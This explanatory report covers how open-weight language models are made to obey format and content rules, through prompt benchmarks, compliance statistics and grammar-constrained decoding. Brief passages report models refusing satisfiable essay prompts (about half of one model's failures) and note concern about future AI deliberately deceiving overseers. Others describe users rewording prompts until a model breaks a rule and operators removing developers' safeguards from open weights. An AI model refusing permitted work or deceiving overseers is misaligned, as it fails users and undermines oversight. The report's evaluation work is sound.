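# Making open-weight language models obey format and content rules

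## What a constraint is and where it can be enforced

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Repeating that prediction produces a whole answer. Developers often need answers to obey a rule, called a constraint. Software that reads the output may accept only valid JSON, a notation for structured data that uses braces, quotation marks and named fields. A children's storytelling service may want stories in which nobody gets hurt. Ways to enforce a constraint range from asking in the prompt to changing the model's parameters.

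How many of those ways a user can try depends on their access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the model on their own machine. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition, which requires the complete weights, the program that splits text into units, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. People often call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers the term inaccurate for most of them. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licence terms and without the training code.

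### How a model generates text

Language models generate text in tokens. A token is often a whole English word with the space before it, but it can also be a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Text in other languages breaks into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Much of the trouble with constraints arises because people write rules about words and events, while the model produces tokens.

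The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support system with only four possible next tokens. The first token's exponential is 12.182 and the four exponentials add up to 19.125, so the first token's probability is 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637.

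| Next token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 | 0.869 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 | 0.043 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | -1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.079 |

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax, and higher values give improbable tokens a better chance of being drawn. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text and, in ordinary generation, never revises it. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats until a special token ends the answer.

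Suppose a rule forbids `deny_request`, and the system breaks it about once in fifty runs when sampling at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces violations to roughly one in 1,300, but some risk remains because softmax never returns zero. Greedy decoding would remove the risk here only because another token happens to score higher; if the forbidden token had the top score, greedy decoding would pick it every time. Some decoders do set probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the *k* most probable tokens and discards the rest, regardless of whether they break a rule. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists grammar-constrained decoding alongside top-k sampling, as a method that discards tokens because they would break a stated grammar.

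A model chooses each token from a finite set, but these choices combine into an enormous number of possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal estimate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of only twenty tokens. Nobody can test them all to establish that a model never breaks a rule.

How a model handles a request depends on which stages of training it has been through. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, so it treats an instruction as text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on many instructions paired with responses, producing an instruction-tuned model. Developers usually add a stage that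 rewards the responses people prefer, and often another that rewards answers a program can verify. That last stage can use constraints directly, since a program can check that a response contains a keyword or parses as JSON, but it may reward the response without checking whether its content is correct.

### What open weights add

When someone uses a closed model through a chat window, the provider may also run a hidden system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's words), a web search, filters on the output and other components, as Michaelov and colleagues describe. If an answer obeys a rule, the user cannot tell which component was responsible. Providers also change their systems, so a measurement of obedience may not hold a month later. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between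 their March and June 2023 versions.

A user who has the weights can keep the model version fixed, see every logit, and retrain the model. The user can also read and overwrite the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and logits. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gives this access as the reason for studying forbidden words in one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the experiments involved replacing activations in chosen layers while the model was answering.

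The line between open and closed models is not completely sharp, because many providers of closed models offer an API, an interface for programs, that exposes more than a chat window does. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial APIs report probabilities for the few most likely tokens while others report none. Some providers let customers pay to retrain a model that stays on the provider's computers. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts models only by adding a fixed list of numbers to the logits at every step, and it learns those numbers from sampled outputs alone. However, Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that provides its activations.

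### Format constraints and content constraints

A format constraint is a rule about the form of an output, such as requiring valid JSON, a four-column table or exactly three paragraphs. A content constraint is a rule about what an output may say, such as a ban on a single word or on a kind of event.

Researchers draw the boundary between format and content in different places. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts keywords and punctuation under content, puts JSON, XML and tables under format, and treats length and output language as separate families. All 9,106 of its training and test items come with checking code. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) derived the ten main types in *CFBench* from instructions written by real users. The content type alone covers rules about words, required elements and meaning. They also found that users often make mutually exclusive demands, which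 no enforcement method can satisfy together.

Whether a rule can be enforced depends on how one would check it, and its label as a format or content rule matters little. For example, "use no commas" looks like a format rule because a comma is a mark on the page, but Ye and colleagues' scheme classifies punctuation as content.

### How a rule can be checked

The constraints that are easiest to enforce have a formal grammar, such as JSON's, which is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which strings are allowed. After each token, software can use the grammar to check whether the unfinished text can still be completed validly, which makes it possible to prevent violations.

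Other constraints need a short program that reads the finished output and returns yes or no. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built on 25 types of such "verifiable instructions", including word counts, required keywords, forbidden words and a ban on commas. The two classes overlap, since a simple grammar can also enforce a ban on commas. But programs can check conditions that no grammar for a single output can express, such as whether the output agrees with another file. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a deterministic check that two files agree.

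A person or a second language model has to judge whether the remaining constraints are met. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) calls length and keyword rules "hard" and rules about style or method of solution "soft", because nobody can write a workable program to check the soft ones. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used ordinary functions to check formatting, lexical and syntactic rules. For semantic and legal rules, it had GPT-4o-mini grade compliance from 1 to 10, and the agreement between that judge and human annotators was 0.82. That is high enough to compare models, but much too low to support a claim that a model never breaks a rule.

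Even rules that look easy to check have edge cases. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are completely verifiable. In their example, a model told to end an email with a given postscript may write the right words in bold, and a simple string comparison marks the answer wrong because of the asterisks that produce the bold. They therefore report a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts a response if it passes once its asterisks, first line or last line are removed. The loose score can accept responses that break a rule, since removing a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

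This report uses three rules of increasing difficulty as recurring examples. The first, "no commas", is about as clear-cut as constraints get. A program can check it by searching for one character, and only small doubts remain, such as whether the Chinese comma, which is encoded differently, counts.

For the rule "Do not name Paris", Rana's checker counts a violation when the forbidden word appears as a whole word, regardless of capitalisation, so "Paris" fails and "Parisian" passes. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "the city on the Seine" also passes. That is correct if the rule only bans the word, but wrong if the rule is meant to keep the answer secret, which takes judgement to check.

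Word matching cannot check whether a story follows the rule "nobody gets hurt." The story can end with "He did not get up again" and contain no word from a list of violent terms, while a sentence full of those terms may describe a surgeon's lecture. Checking the rule requires understanding the events, and the people who write it have to define what counts as "somebody" and what counts as "hurt."

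### Where a rule can be enforced

A constraint can be applied at five points. The prompt can state the rule, though the model may not follow it. During token selection, the decoder can block or penalise tokens that would break the rule. Further training can change the weights so that the model is more likely to follow the rule even when the prompt doesn't state it. Steering pushes the model's internal activations during generation in a direction associated with the wanted behaviour. After generation, a filter can check the output and discard it if it breaks the rule.

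Prompts, token selection and output filters can be combined, but they suit different rules. Token selection works best for rules that software can check on a half-written text, such as grammars. A filter can use any checker, including another model, but some of the generated text will be discarded. A prompt can include any rule that a person can put into words, but it has only a weak effect on a base model, which has not learned to follow requests.

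### Guarantees, rates and whose rule it is

A guarantee means that the way the system works makes it impossible for any output to break the rule. A compliance rate is the share of outputs in a sample that satisfied the rule. Prompting, retraining and steering only shift probabilities, so they can achieve a high compliance rate but not a guarantee. Blocking tokens can guarantee a rule that can be written as a grammar, provided that generation isn't cut off before the text is complete. A filter can guarantee a rule only if its checker is exact, as with a program that searches for commas. A filter that relies on a trained classifier will make the same mistakes as the classifier. Any such guarantee covers only the stated rule, so *The Constraint Tax* (2026) records whether an output fits its schema (the machine-readable description of the required fields) separately from whether the answer in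 it is right.

Compliance rates depend on whether they are counted per instruction or per prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' 2023 results, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of individual instructions under the strict check, but satisfied every instruction in only 76.89% of prompts. A model may also satisfy a rule by default, without being given it. *Harness-IF* ran its tasks with the rule left out to identify such cases, but only 287 of its 642 rules received a consistent label, so the baseline is uncertain for more than half. Even if 1,000 independent trials produce no violation, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

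Safety researchers took an interest because they worry about future systems for which a single act, such as deliberately deceiving the people in charge, could be disastrous, even if such failures were rare. A harmless rule about stories let them practise reducing failures towards zero on models that already existed.

Enforcement also depends on who sets the rule. An operator who wants valid JSON controls every point of enforcement and has no reason to defeat the rule. A developer may want the model to refuse help with a crime when the person running it wants the opposite. If the developer offers the model only as a closed service, it can back up training with a hidden system prompt and filters. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model writes the system prompt and decides whether to use filters, so the developer's rule holds only to the extent that training built it into the weights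 and the new operator leaves them unchanged.

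## Asking for the constraint in the prompt

The simplest way to ask a model to follow a rule is to write it into the prompt, as in "use no commas" or "nobody gets hurt." This does not guarantee that the model will comply, so researchers use benchmarks to measure how often models do. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

### How the benchmarks work

IFEval set the pattern in 2023. One of its 541 prompts is a request for an email of at least 500 words that includes the keywords "correlated" and "experiencing". The prompts are short and contain only 1.5 constraints on average, according to a comparison in *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

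Later benchmarks used more constraints or more realistic prompts. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds one constraint at a time. A request for five films becomes one for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films from before 1990, and so on up to five constraints. Nearly half of the 820 instructions are open-ended, so GPT-4 judges many of the answers. It receives the whole sequence of prompts, which helps it identify each added constraint.

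Ye and colleagues gave MulDimIF four levels of difficulty. Level I has one or two constraints from a single category, such as length, while Level IV has four to eight constraints from four categories. Average accuracy across 18 models, all of them now old, fell from 80.8% at Level I to 36.8% at Level IV. Accuracy also varied with how the prompt stated the rules. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 68% of prompts that included three worked examples, 54% of those that listed the rules, and 48% of those that wove the rules into the request.

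AGENTIF uses instructions for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Qi and colleagues combined the system prompts of 50 real agents with user requests to make 707 instructions that average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. Some constraints restrict which tools the model may call, and others apply only under a condition, such as a rule for answers of more than 100 words.

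In *ReFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues wrote a separate checker for each of ten FormatBench tasks. One task is to split text into captions with at most 42 characters per line and two lines per block, and another is to write code that compiles.

A model's constraint-level score is the percentage of constraints it satisfies, and its prompt-level score is the percentage of answers that satisfy every constraint. The more constraints each prompt contains, the larger the gap between the two scores can be. Suppose a model answers four prompts with five constraints each and breaks four of the twenty constraints. Its constraint-level score is 80%. Its prompt-level score is zero if it breaks one constraint in each answer, but 75% if all four broken constraints are in the same answer. On AGENTIF, the open-weight model QwQ-32B satisfied 58.1% of constraints but only 27.2% of whole instructions, and no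 other model tested, open or closed, did better on whole instructions.

Scores also depend on the checker. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test in which Harada and colleagues gave models ten IFEval instructions at once. A judge model rated 65.7% of the answers fully compliant, while a program accepted 21.3%.

### Open-weight and closed models in 2026

Current open-weight models score close to the maximum on IFEval. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, ranked the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B first of 64 models, with a score of 95.0%. Scores this high make the benchmark unable to distinguish between good models. Tests with more constraints show a clear gap between open and closed models.

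In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays that each had to follow 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including ones that set the exact closing sentence and number of paragraphs. The others required or banned particular words. Each cell in the table gives the share of 160 essays that satisfied every rule.

| Model | Weights | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
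|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | closed | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | closed | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | open | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | open | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Eliav ran the two Qwen models with their reasoning mode off, which may have lowered their scores.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, all of which a program could check. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in 64.2% of prompts and Claude 4.7 Opus in 49.6%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so in 22.4%, followed by Llama 4 Maverick at 15.0%, Qwen 3 235B at 12.6% and Kimi K2.6 at 7.2%.

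These figures probably exaggerate the gap. DeepSeek used much of its output token limit on reasoning. With a higher limit, it fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Claude 4.7 Opus had also risen from tenth place to second when its limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. In a third of its responses, Kimi left out the tags that mark the final answer, so the checker scored everything Kimi had written.

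Rankings also change with the choice of constraints. On IFBench, a harder test from the research institute Ai2, Grok 4.20 led with 82.9% in May 2026, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59% (Ai2, 2026).

### How failures add up

Suppose a model satisfies each of ten constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it satisfies all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To satisfy all ten 95% of the time, it would need to satisfy each one 99.5% of the time. Eliav's smaller Qwen model is close to the first case, since its 58.8% success rate with ten constraints is what a model would get by satisfying each one independently 94.8% of the time.

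If the failures are not independent, the joint rate can lie anywhere between 50% and 95%. It is 95% when all ten failures always occur together, in the same 5% of answers, and 50% when they never coincide, because the ten failure rates of 5% then add up to 50%.

To see which case is realistic, Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints failed in the same answer. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the two always fail together), the average was 0.067, but pairs that depend on the same feature of the text reached about 0.5. For example, an acrostic needs a particular number of sentences, so an answer with too few sentences breaks both the acrostic rule and the sentence-count rule. Refusals also cause joint failures, because a model that declines to write an essay breaks most of the rules about it. About half of GPT-5.2's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals.

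Constraints may also compete with each other, as when a tight word limit leaves no room for required citations. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a test of three commercial models, attributes the loss of compliance to interference between instructions. Vasileva found almost no sign of such interference, but the two results may be compatible, because Vasileva's software discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy, about 98% of the candidates at twelve constraints. Nobody does this filtering for a system prompt to which several people have added rules over a year, so those rules may be impossible to satisfy together.

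The pass rate for each constraint falls as more are added, even when no particular pair interferes. In Vasileva's data, the average constraint had a pass rate of 72% on its own. Each further constraint reduced that rate to about 92% of its previous value, and with eight constraints it was 41%. Eliav's figures for Claude Sonnet 5 are consistent with this. Each extra rule eliminated about 2% of the remaining perfect essays between 10 and 20 rules, and nearly 6% between 20 and 40. A developer who tests each rule separately and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate how often the model follows all of them.

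Multiplying a pooled average can also mislead in the other direction, by underestimating how often all the constraints are met. Eight constraints at 41% each give a product below 0.1%, yet Vasileva's models satisfied all eight in 5.7% of prompts. The average combines strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, and most of the successes come from the favourable combinations.

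The type of rule matters as much as the number, so there is no single number of constraints that a model can follow. Across all of Vasileva's prompts, models avoided a forbidden word in 90% of checks and avoided digits in 83%, but wrote the required number of paragraphs in only 40%. As more rules were added, compliance fell most for those that require the model to keep count throughout the answer. A ban on commas is closer to the ban on digits, so in a long list of rules, models should follow it more reliably than an exact length. Kutomanov tested a still simpler kind of rule, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and found that GPT-4o mini, an older closed model, could handle about 37 at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

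Some answers also pass a check without serving its purpose. Vasileva's test included a rule that required code blocks, and in 82.4% of the answers that passed it, the model wrote the opening and closing marks with nothing between them.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Agent instructions are much harder for models to follow than IFEval prompts. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but satisfied only 58.5% of the constraints in AGENTIF. Qi and colleagues found that success declined as instructions grew longer. Agent prompts are also harder because they contain kinds of rule that IFEval lacks. GPT-4o satisfied 58.0% of the constraints that were stated plainly, but 35.1% of those that applied only under a condition. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed.

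Advice about where to put a rule does not transfer well between models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found that Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models complied more with constraints near the end of the prompt, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not. Nearly all of them did distinctly worse with more than 15 constraints. Vasileva, who used at most 12, found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether models followed it. Eliav found that placement affected even two models from the same developer differently. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt was better by 5.1 percentage points for Qwen 35B but worse by 1.8 points for Qwen 27B. Headings and bullet points did not reliably help any of the five models in that study.

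Compliance also falls as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov's review describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which constraints stay in force for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In an earlier test from the same review, in which models answered questions about images, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models could evidently follow many of these rules but failed to apply them without the reminder.

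### Rewording, repetition and the worst case

A prompt that works may stop working after a small edit. Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026), in *FMBench*, warn that slight changes of phrasing can cause disproportionate formatting errors. To measure the effect of such changes, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt: three rephrasings, three that added a requirement without affecting the original ones, and three that slightly changed the task or a constraint. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words became a request for around 450.

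A model received credit for a prompt only if it passed all ten versions. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the open-weight models, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Rephrasing alone caused little of the drop in compliance. Llama passed the original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of cases, but only about 80% when the three variants added a requirement or changed the task. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied only the number in a word limit. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures.

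If Llama's failures were independent across the ten versions, it would pass all ten only 44% of the time. The actual figure is 71.0%, which means that its failures cluster in certain families of prompts. An average conceals this clustering. Two models could each comply in 95% of runs, for example, with the first having a 5% chance of failure on every prompt and the second always failing on one prompt in twenty. A measure called pass^k distinguishes them by counting a prompt as passed only if all *k* runs of it pass. With ten runs, the first model scores about 60% and the second 95%. The operator of the first model can check each answer and try again after a failure. Trying again doesn't help with the second model, so its operator has to find the prompts that always fail and change them.

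Averages over different tasks hide even larger differences. Llama 3 8B averaged 54.8% on FormatBench, but it scored 97.0% on multiple-choice questions and 0.2% on syntactic parsing, so the average isn't useful to someone who needs parse trees. Yao and colleagues tested models that are now old, but a current model's average could hide a similar spread.

Repeated trials still cover only the prompts the researchers chose. Both Dong and colleagues and Vasileva also used greedy decoding for their main scores, so those scores leave out the variation that sampling adds. Even a true compliance rate of 99.9% would mean about a thousand violations in a million requests, and a user who wants to break the rule can keep rewording the prompt until the model violates it.

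Several attempts can raise the success rate if a program picks out an answer that passes. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B with three attempts at each prompt beat Llama 3.3 70B with one on all ten versions. The gains levelled off at around twelve attempts. Retries helped less on Vasileva's prompts, which had more constraints. Five attempts raised Llama 4 Maverick's prompt-level score by at most 24 points, compared with the 51 points expected if the attempts had been independent. The five answers almost always differed in wording but tended to fail in the same way. Asking models to plan before writing did not consistently improve results. Asking them to check and revise their answer added 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.

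## Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Unlike a prompt, constrained decoding prevents the model from choosing tokens that break the rule. Before the decoder picks each token, a program called a grammar engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and blocks the rest. This requires access to the logits, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

### The masking loop

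Generation with a grammar engine repeats the same steps for every token:

1. The engine reads the newest token and updates its record of which part of the rule the text has reached.
2. It marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or blocked. The list of marks is called a mask.
3. The decoder replaces the logit of every blocked token with minus infinity.
4. The decoder applies softmax and picks a token as usual.

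The mask also covers the special token that ends the answer, so the model cannot stop while a bracket is still open.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for allowing a token. Let *L* be the set of all strings that satisfy the rule, and *x* the text so far. A token *v* is valid if some further text *y* puts *xvy* in *L*. The engine therefore has to look ahead and block any token after which no continuation could satisfy the rule, even if the token itself breaks nothing yet.

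Softmax gives a token with a logit of minus infinity a probability of exactly zero at any temperature, because *e* raised to minus infinity is zero. In the customer-support example from the first section, blocking `deny_request` leaves three exponentials that add up to 18.757. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145, in the same proportions to one another as before. Masking preserves these proportions within a single step, but repeated masking can still distort the relative probabilities of whole answers.

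### A small schema, token by token

Suppose a program needs the answer to a yes-or-no question as a JSON object with one field, `ok`, whose value is `true` or `false`. If the grammar permits no spaces, only two strings are valid: `{"ok":true}` and `{"ok":false}`. Suppose also that the model's vocabulary has only twelve tokens: `Sure`, `{`, `{"`, `"`, `ok`, `":`, `:`, `true`, `false`, `yes`, `}` and the end marker. The table shows one possible run.

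| Step | Text so far | Tokens allowed | Highest logit before masking | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` | `{"` |
| 2 | `{"` | `ok` | `ok` | `ok` |
| 3 | `{"ok` | `"` and `":` | `":` | `":` |
| 4 | `{"ok":` | `true` and `false` | `yes` | `true` |
| 5 | `{"ok":true` | `}` | `}` | `}` |
| 6 | `{"ok":true}` | end marker | end marker | end marker |

The mask changes the outcome at step 1, where it prevents a chatty opening, and at step 4, where it prevents a value of the wrong type. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 8B often made these mistakes, adding explanations around its JSON or using an unexpected type. A mask raised the share of its function calls that were syntactically correct from 62% to 100%. The model still chooses between `true` and `false`, so a valid answer can be wrong.

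Only one token is allowed at steps 2 and 5, so software can append it without running the model. Guidance, one of the engines tested in *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), saves time this way. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures the freedom a mask leaves by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. The run above has 3 bits of freedom, compared with about 21.5 bits for six unrestricted choices from twelve tokens. Two of those 3 bits only affect how the same characters are divided into tokens.

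### Finite states and stacks

To compute each mask for this schema, the engine only needs to remember how far the text has progressed through one of the two valid strings. A finite automaton tracks this progress with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and character. One state is the start, and one or more are accepting states, where the text may end. The smallest automaton for `{"ok":true}` and `{"ok":false}` has 15 live states.

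*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. A token is valid if reading its characters one by one ends in a live state. The rule "no commas" needs only one live state, because every character except the comma leads back to it. The mask is therefore the same at every step and blocks every token that contains a comma.

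A regular expression is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings, such as `[0-9]+` for one or more digits. Finite automata recognise exactly the sets that regular expressions describe, which are called regular languages.

A finite automaton cannot handle unlimited nesting. JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth, and each opening bracket needs its own closing bracket. An automaton with 100 states can distinguish at most 100 situations, so with deep enough nesting, two depths must share a state, and the automaton will accept the wrong number of closing brackets. A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, a memory that gives direct access only to the newest item. An opening bracket puts an item on the stack, and the matching closing bracket removes it. After `{"a":[1,[2`, the stack holds an object and two lists, with the inner list on top. The engine can allow `]` but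 must block `}` until both lists are closed. Pushdown automata recognise the languages of context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. Such grammars cover JSON and the syntax of most programming languages.

Many practical tasks do not need the stack. The set of all JSON texts is context-free, but the texts that fit a particular schema usually form a regular language, because the schema limits the nesting (Koo, Liu and He, 2024, *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*). A schema that refers to itself, such as one for comments with replies to replies, still needs the stack. A length limit also makes the stack unnecessary. An output of at most 100 characters has room for at most 50 matched pairs of brackets, so a large enough finite automaton could track them all, though the equivalent pushdown automaton is generally much smaller.

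### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Programming-language grammars normally describe text in units such as names, operators and brackets. A language model's tokens are based on how often characters occur together, so their boundaries often fall elsewhere. In Koo and colleagues' example, a grammar divides the call `foo(x="bar")` into `foo`, `(`, `x`, `=`, `"bar"` and `)`. A language model might divide it into `foo`, `(`, `x="`, `ba`, `r` and `")`. The token `x="` contains a variable name, an operator and the start of the quoted text.

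An engine could avoid the problem by allowing only tokens that fit the grammar's units, but this can change which answer wins. Koo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can produce two calls, each in two ways:

| Tokens | Resulting text | Model's score | Fits the grammar's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fo`, `o(1`, `2`, `3)` | `foo(123)` | 0.4 | no |
| `bar`, `(`, `456`, `)` | `bar(456)` | 0.3 | yes |
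| `foo`, `(`, `123`, `)` | `foo(123)` | 0.2 | yes |
| `ba`, `r(4`, `5`, `6)` | `bar(456)` | 0.1 | no |

If every way of dividing the text into tokens is allowed, `foo(123)` has a total score of 0.6 and `bar(456)` has 0.4. If the engine blocks tokens that cross unit boundaries, `foo(123)` drops to 0.2 and `bar(456)` to 0.3, so the ranking reverses even though both calls are valid.

Another difficulty is that the text generated so far may end partway through a name or other unit. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives the example of a model that has written `def f`, the start of a Python function definition. A conventional parser, which works out a text's grammatical structure, would treat `f` as the complete name. But the next token may be `oo(`, which completes the name `foo` and opens a bracket. The engine therefore has to allow tokens that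 extend the name as well as tokens that can follow it.

With a stack, whether a token is valid can also depend on much earlier text. The token `]}` closes a list and then an object, so it is valid only if the current list sits directly inside an object. Checking every token against the stack takes time because a vocabulary can have more than 250,000 entries and the check runs at every step. Precomputing a mask for every possible stack is impossible because unlimited nesting allows infinitely many stacks.

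### Earlier ways of forcing an output

Researchers forced particular words into the output of translation systems before they enforced whole grammars. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, built on beam search, which keeps several promising unfinished outputs at each step instead of one. They kept a separate group of outputs for each number of required tokens included so far, and returned the best output from the group that had them all. Computation grew in proportion to the number of required tokens. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) avoided that growth by sharing one beam of fixed size among the groups. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, showed that the grid method tends to insert the easier words before the harder ones.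 Their modified version removes this bias and finds outputs to which the model assigns a higher probability.

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) enforced the rules of a full formal language, the database query language SQL. At each step, a parser checked the few most probable tokens, and the decoder kept only those that passed. The share of unusable queries from a model with about three billion parameters fell from 12% to 2%. In the remaining 2%, the search found no valid query, which can happen when it considers only a few tokens per step. Checking raised the average time per query from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. Checking only finished queries produced much smaller gains unless the search kept many candidates, because most of the search effort went into queries that already contained errors.

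*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) extended the approach beyond code. It gives grammars for 14 language-processing tasks, 13 of which need a new grammar for each input. When the task is to identify which person or place a name refers to, for example, the grammar lists the candidates for that name. Where text could be split into tokens in more than one way, the method added spaces between brackets, a workaround that depended on the model's vocabulary. The method also could not run on OpenAI's models at the time, because the API did not provide all token probabilities.

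### Computing the mask quickly

Before generation starts, Willard and Louf's program, Outlines, tests which tokens a finite automaton could read from each of its states and stores the answers in an index. They give an example with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the index allows everything except `A`. If the model picks `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so the index allows only `42` and `1` next. During generation, Outlines looks up the current state in the index, which on average takes the same time whatever the size of the vocabulary. The alternative at the time was to check every token in the vocabulary at each step, roughly 50,000 for GPT-2.

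Building the index can be slow. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Outlines took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to prepare a schema, depending on the collection of schemas. vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models to many users at once, originally relied on Outlines, and preparing one request could delay all the others in the same batch. Koo and colleagues reduced preparation for a JSON schema from tens of seconds to a few milliseconds. They represented the conversion of tokens into characters as an automaton and merged it with the automaton for the rule, which let them use existing, highly optimised software. They also proved that the merged automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the resulting text satisfies the rule. Their system raised the share of Gemma 2B's answers that fitted the required schema from 9% to 100%.

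XGrammar handles context-free grammars, for which no finite index can cover every stack. Dong, Ruan and colleagues noticed that the top of the stack alone determines whether most tokens are valid. A token that stays inside the current grammar rule, or opens a new one within it, can be judged without looking deeper. Only a token that finishes the current rule and continues into the surrounding text, such as `]}`, requires checking the rest of the stack. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 1,134 tokens needed this check. The engine also precomputes what can follow each grammar rule, which eliminates most of these tokens in advance and leaves 120 to check during generation.

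These and other optimisations cut the time to compute a mask for general JSON from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU calculates the logits, so the delay is barely noticeable. When following a JSON schema, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.2 milliseconds per token without XGrammar and 6.3 with it.

Li and colleagues' method, parser stack classification, removes the remaining checks. A parser's stack is a sequence of symbols, which an automaton can read from top to bottom. Li and colleagues proved that for any token, the combinations of parser state and stack that permit it form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. For example, the token `]}` is valid for every stack with a list on top and an object directly below, regardless of what is further down. Before generation, the method builds an automaton for every token and merges them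 into one. During generation, the merged automaton reads the current stack once and ends in a state that has a precomputed mask of valid tokens.

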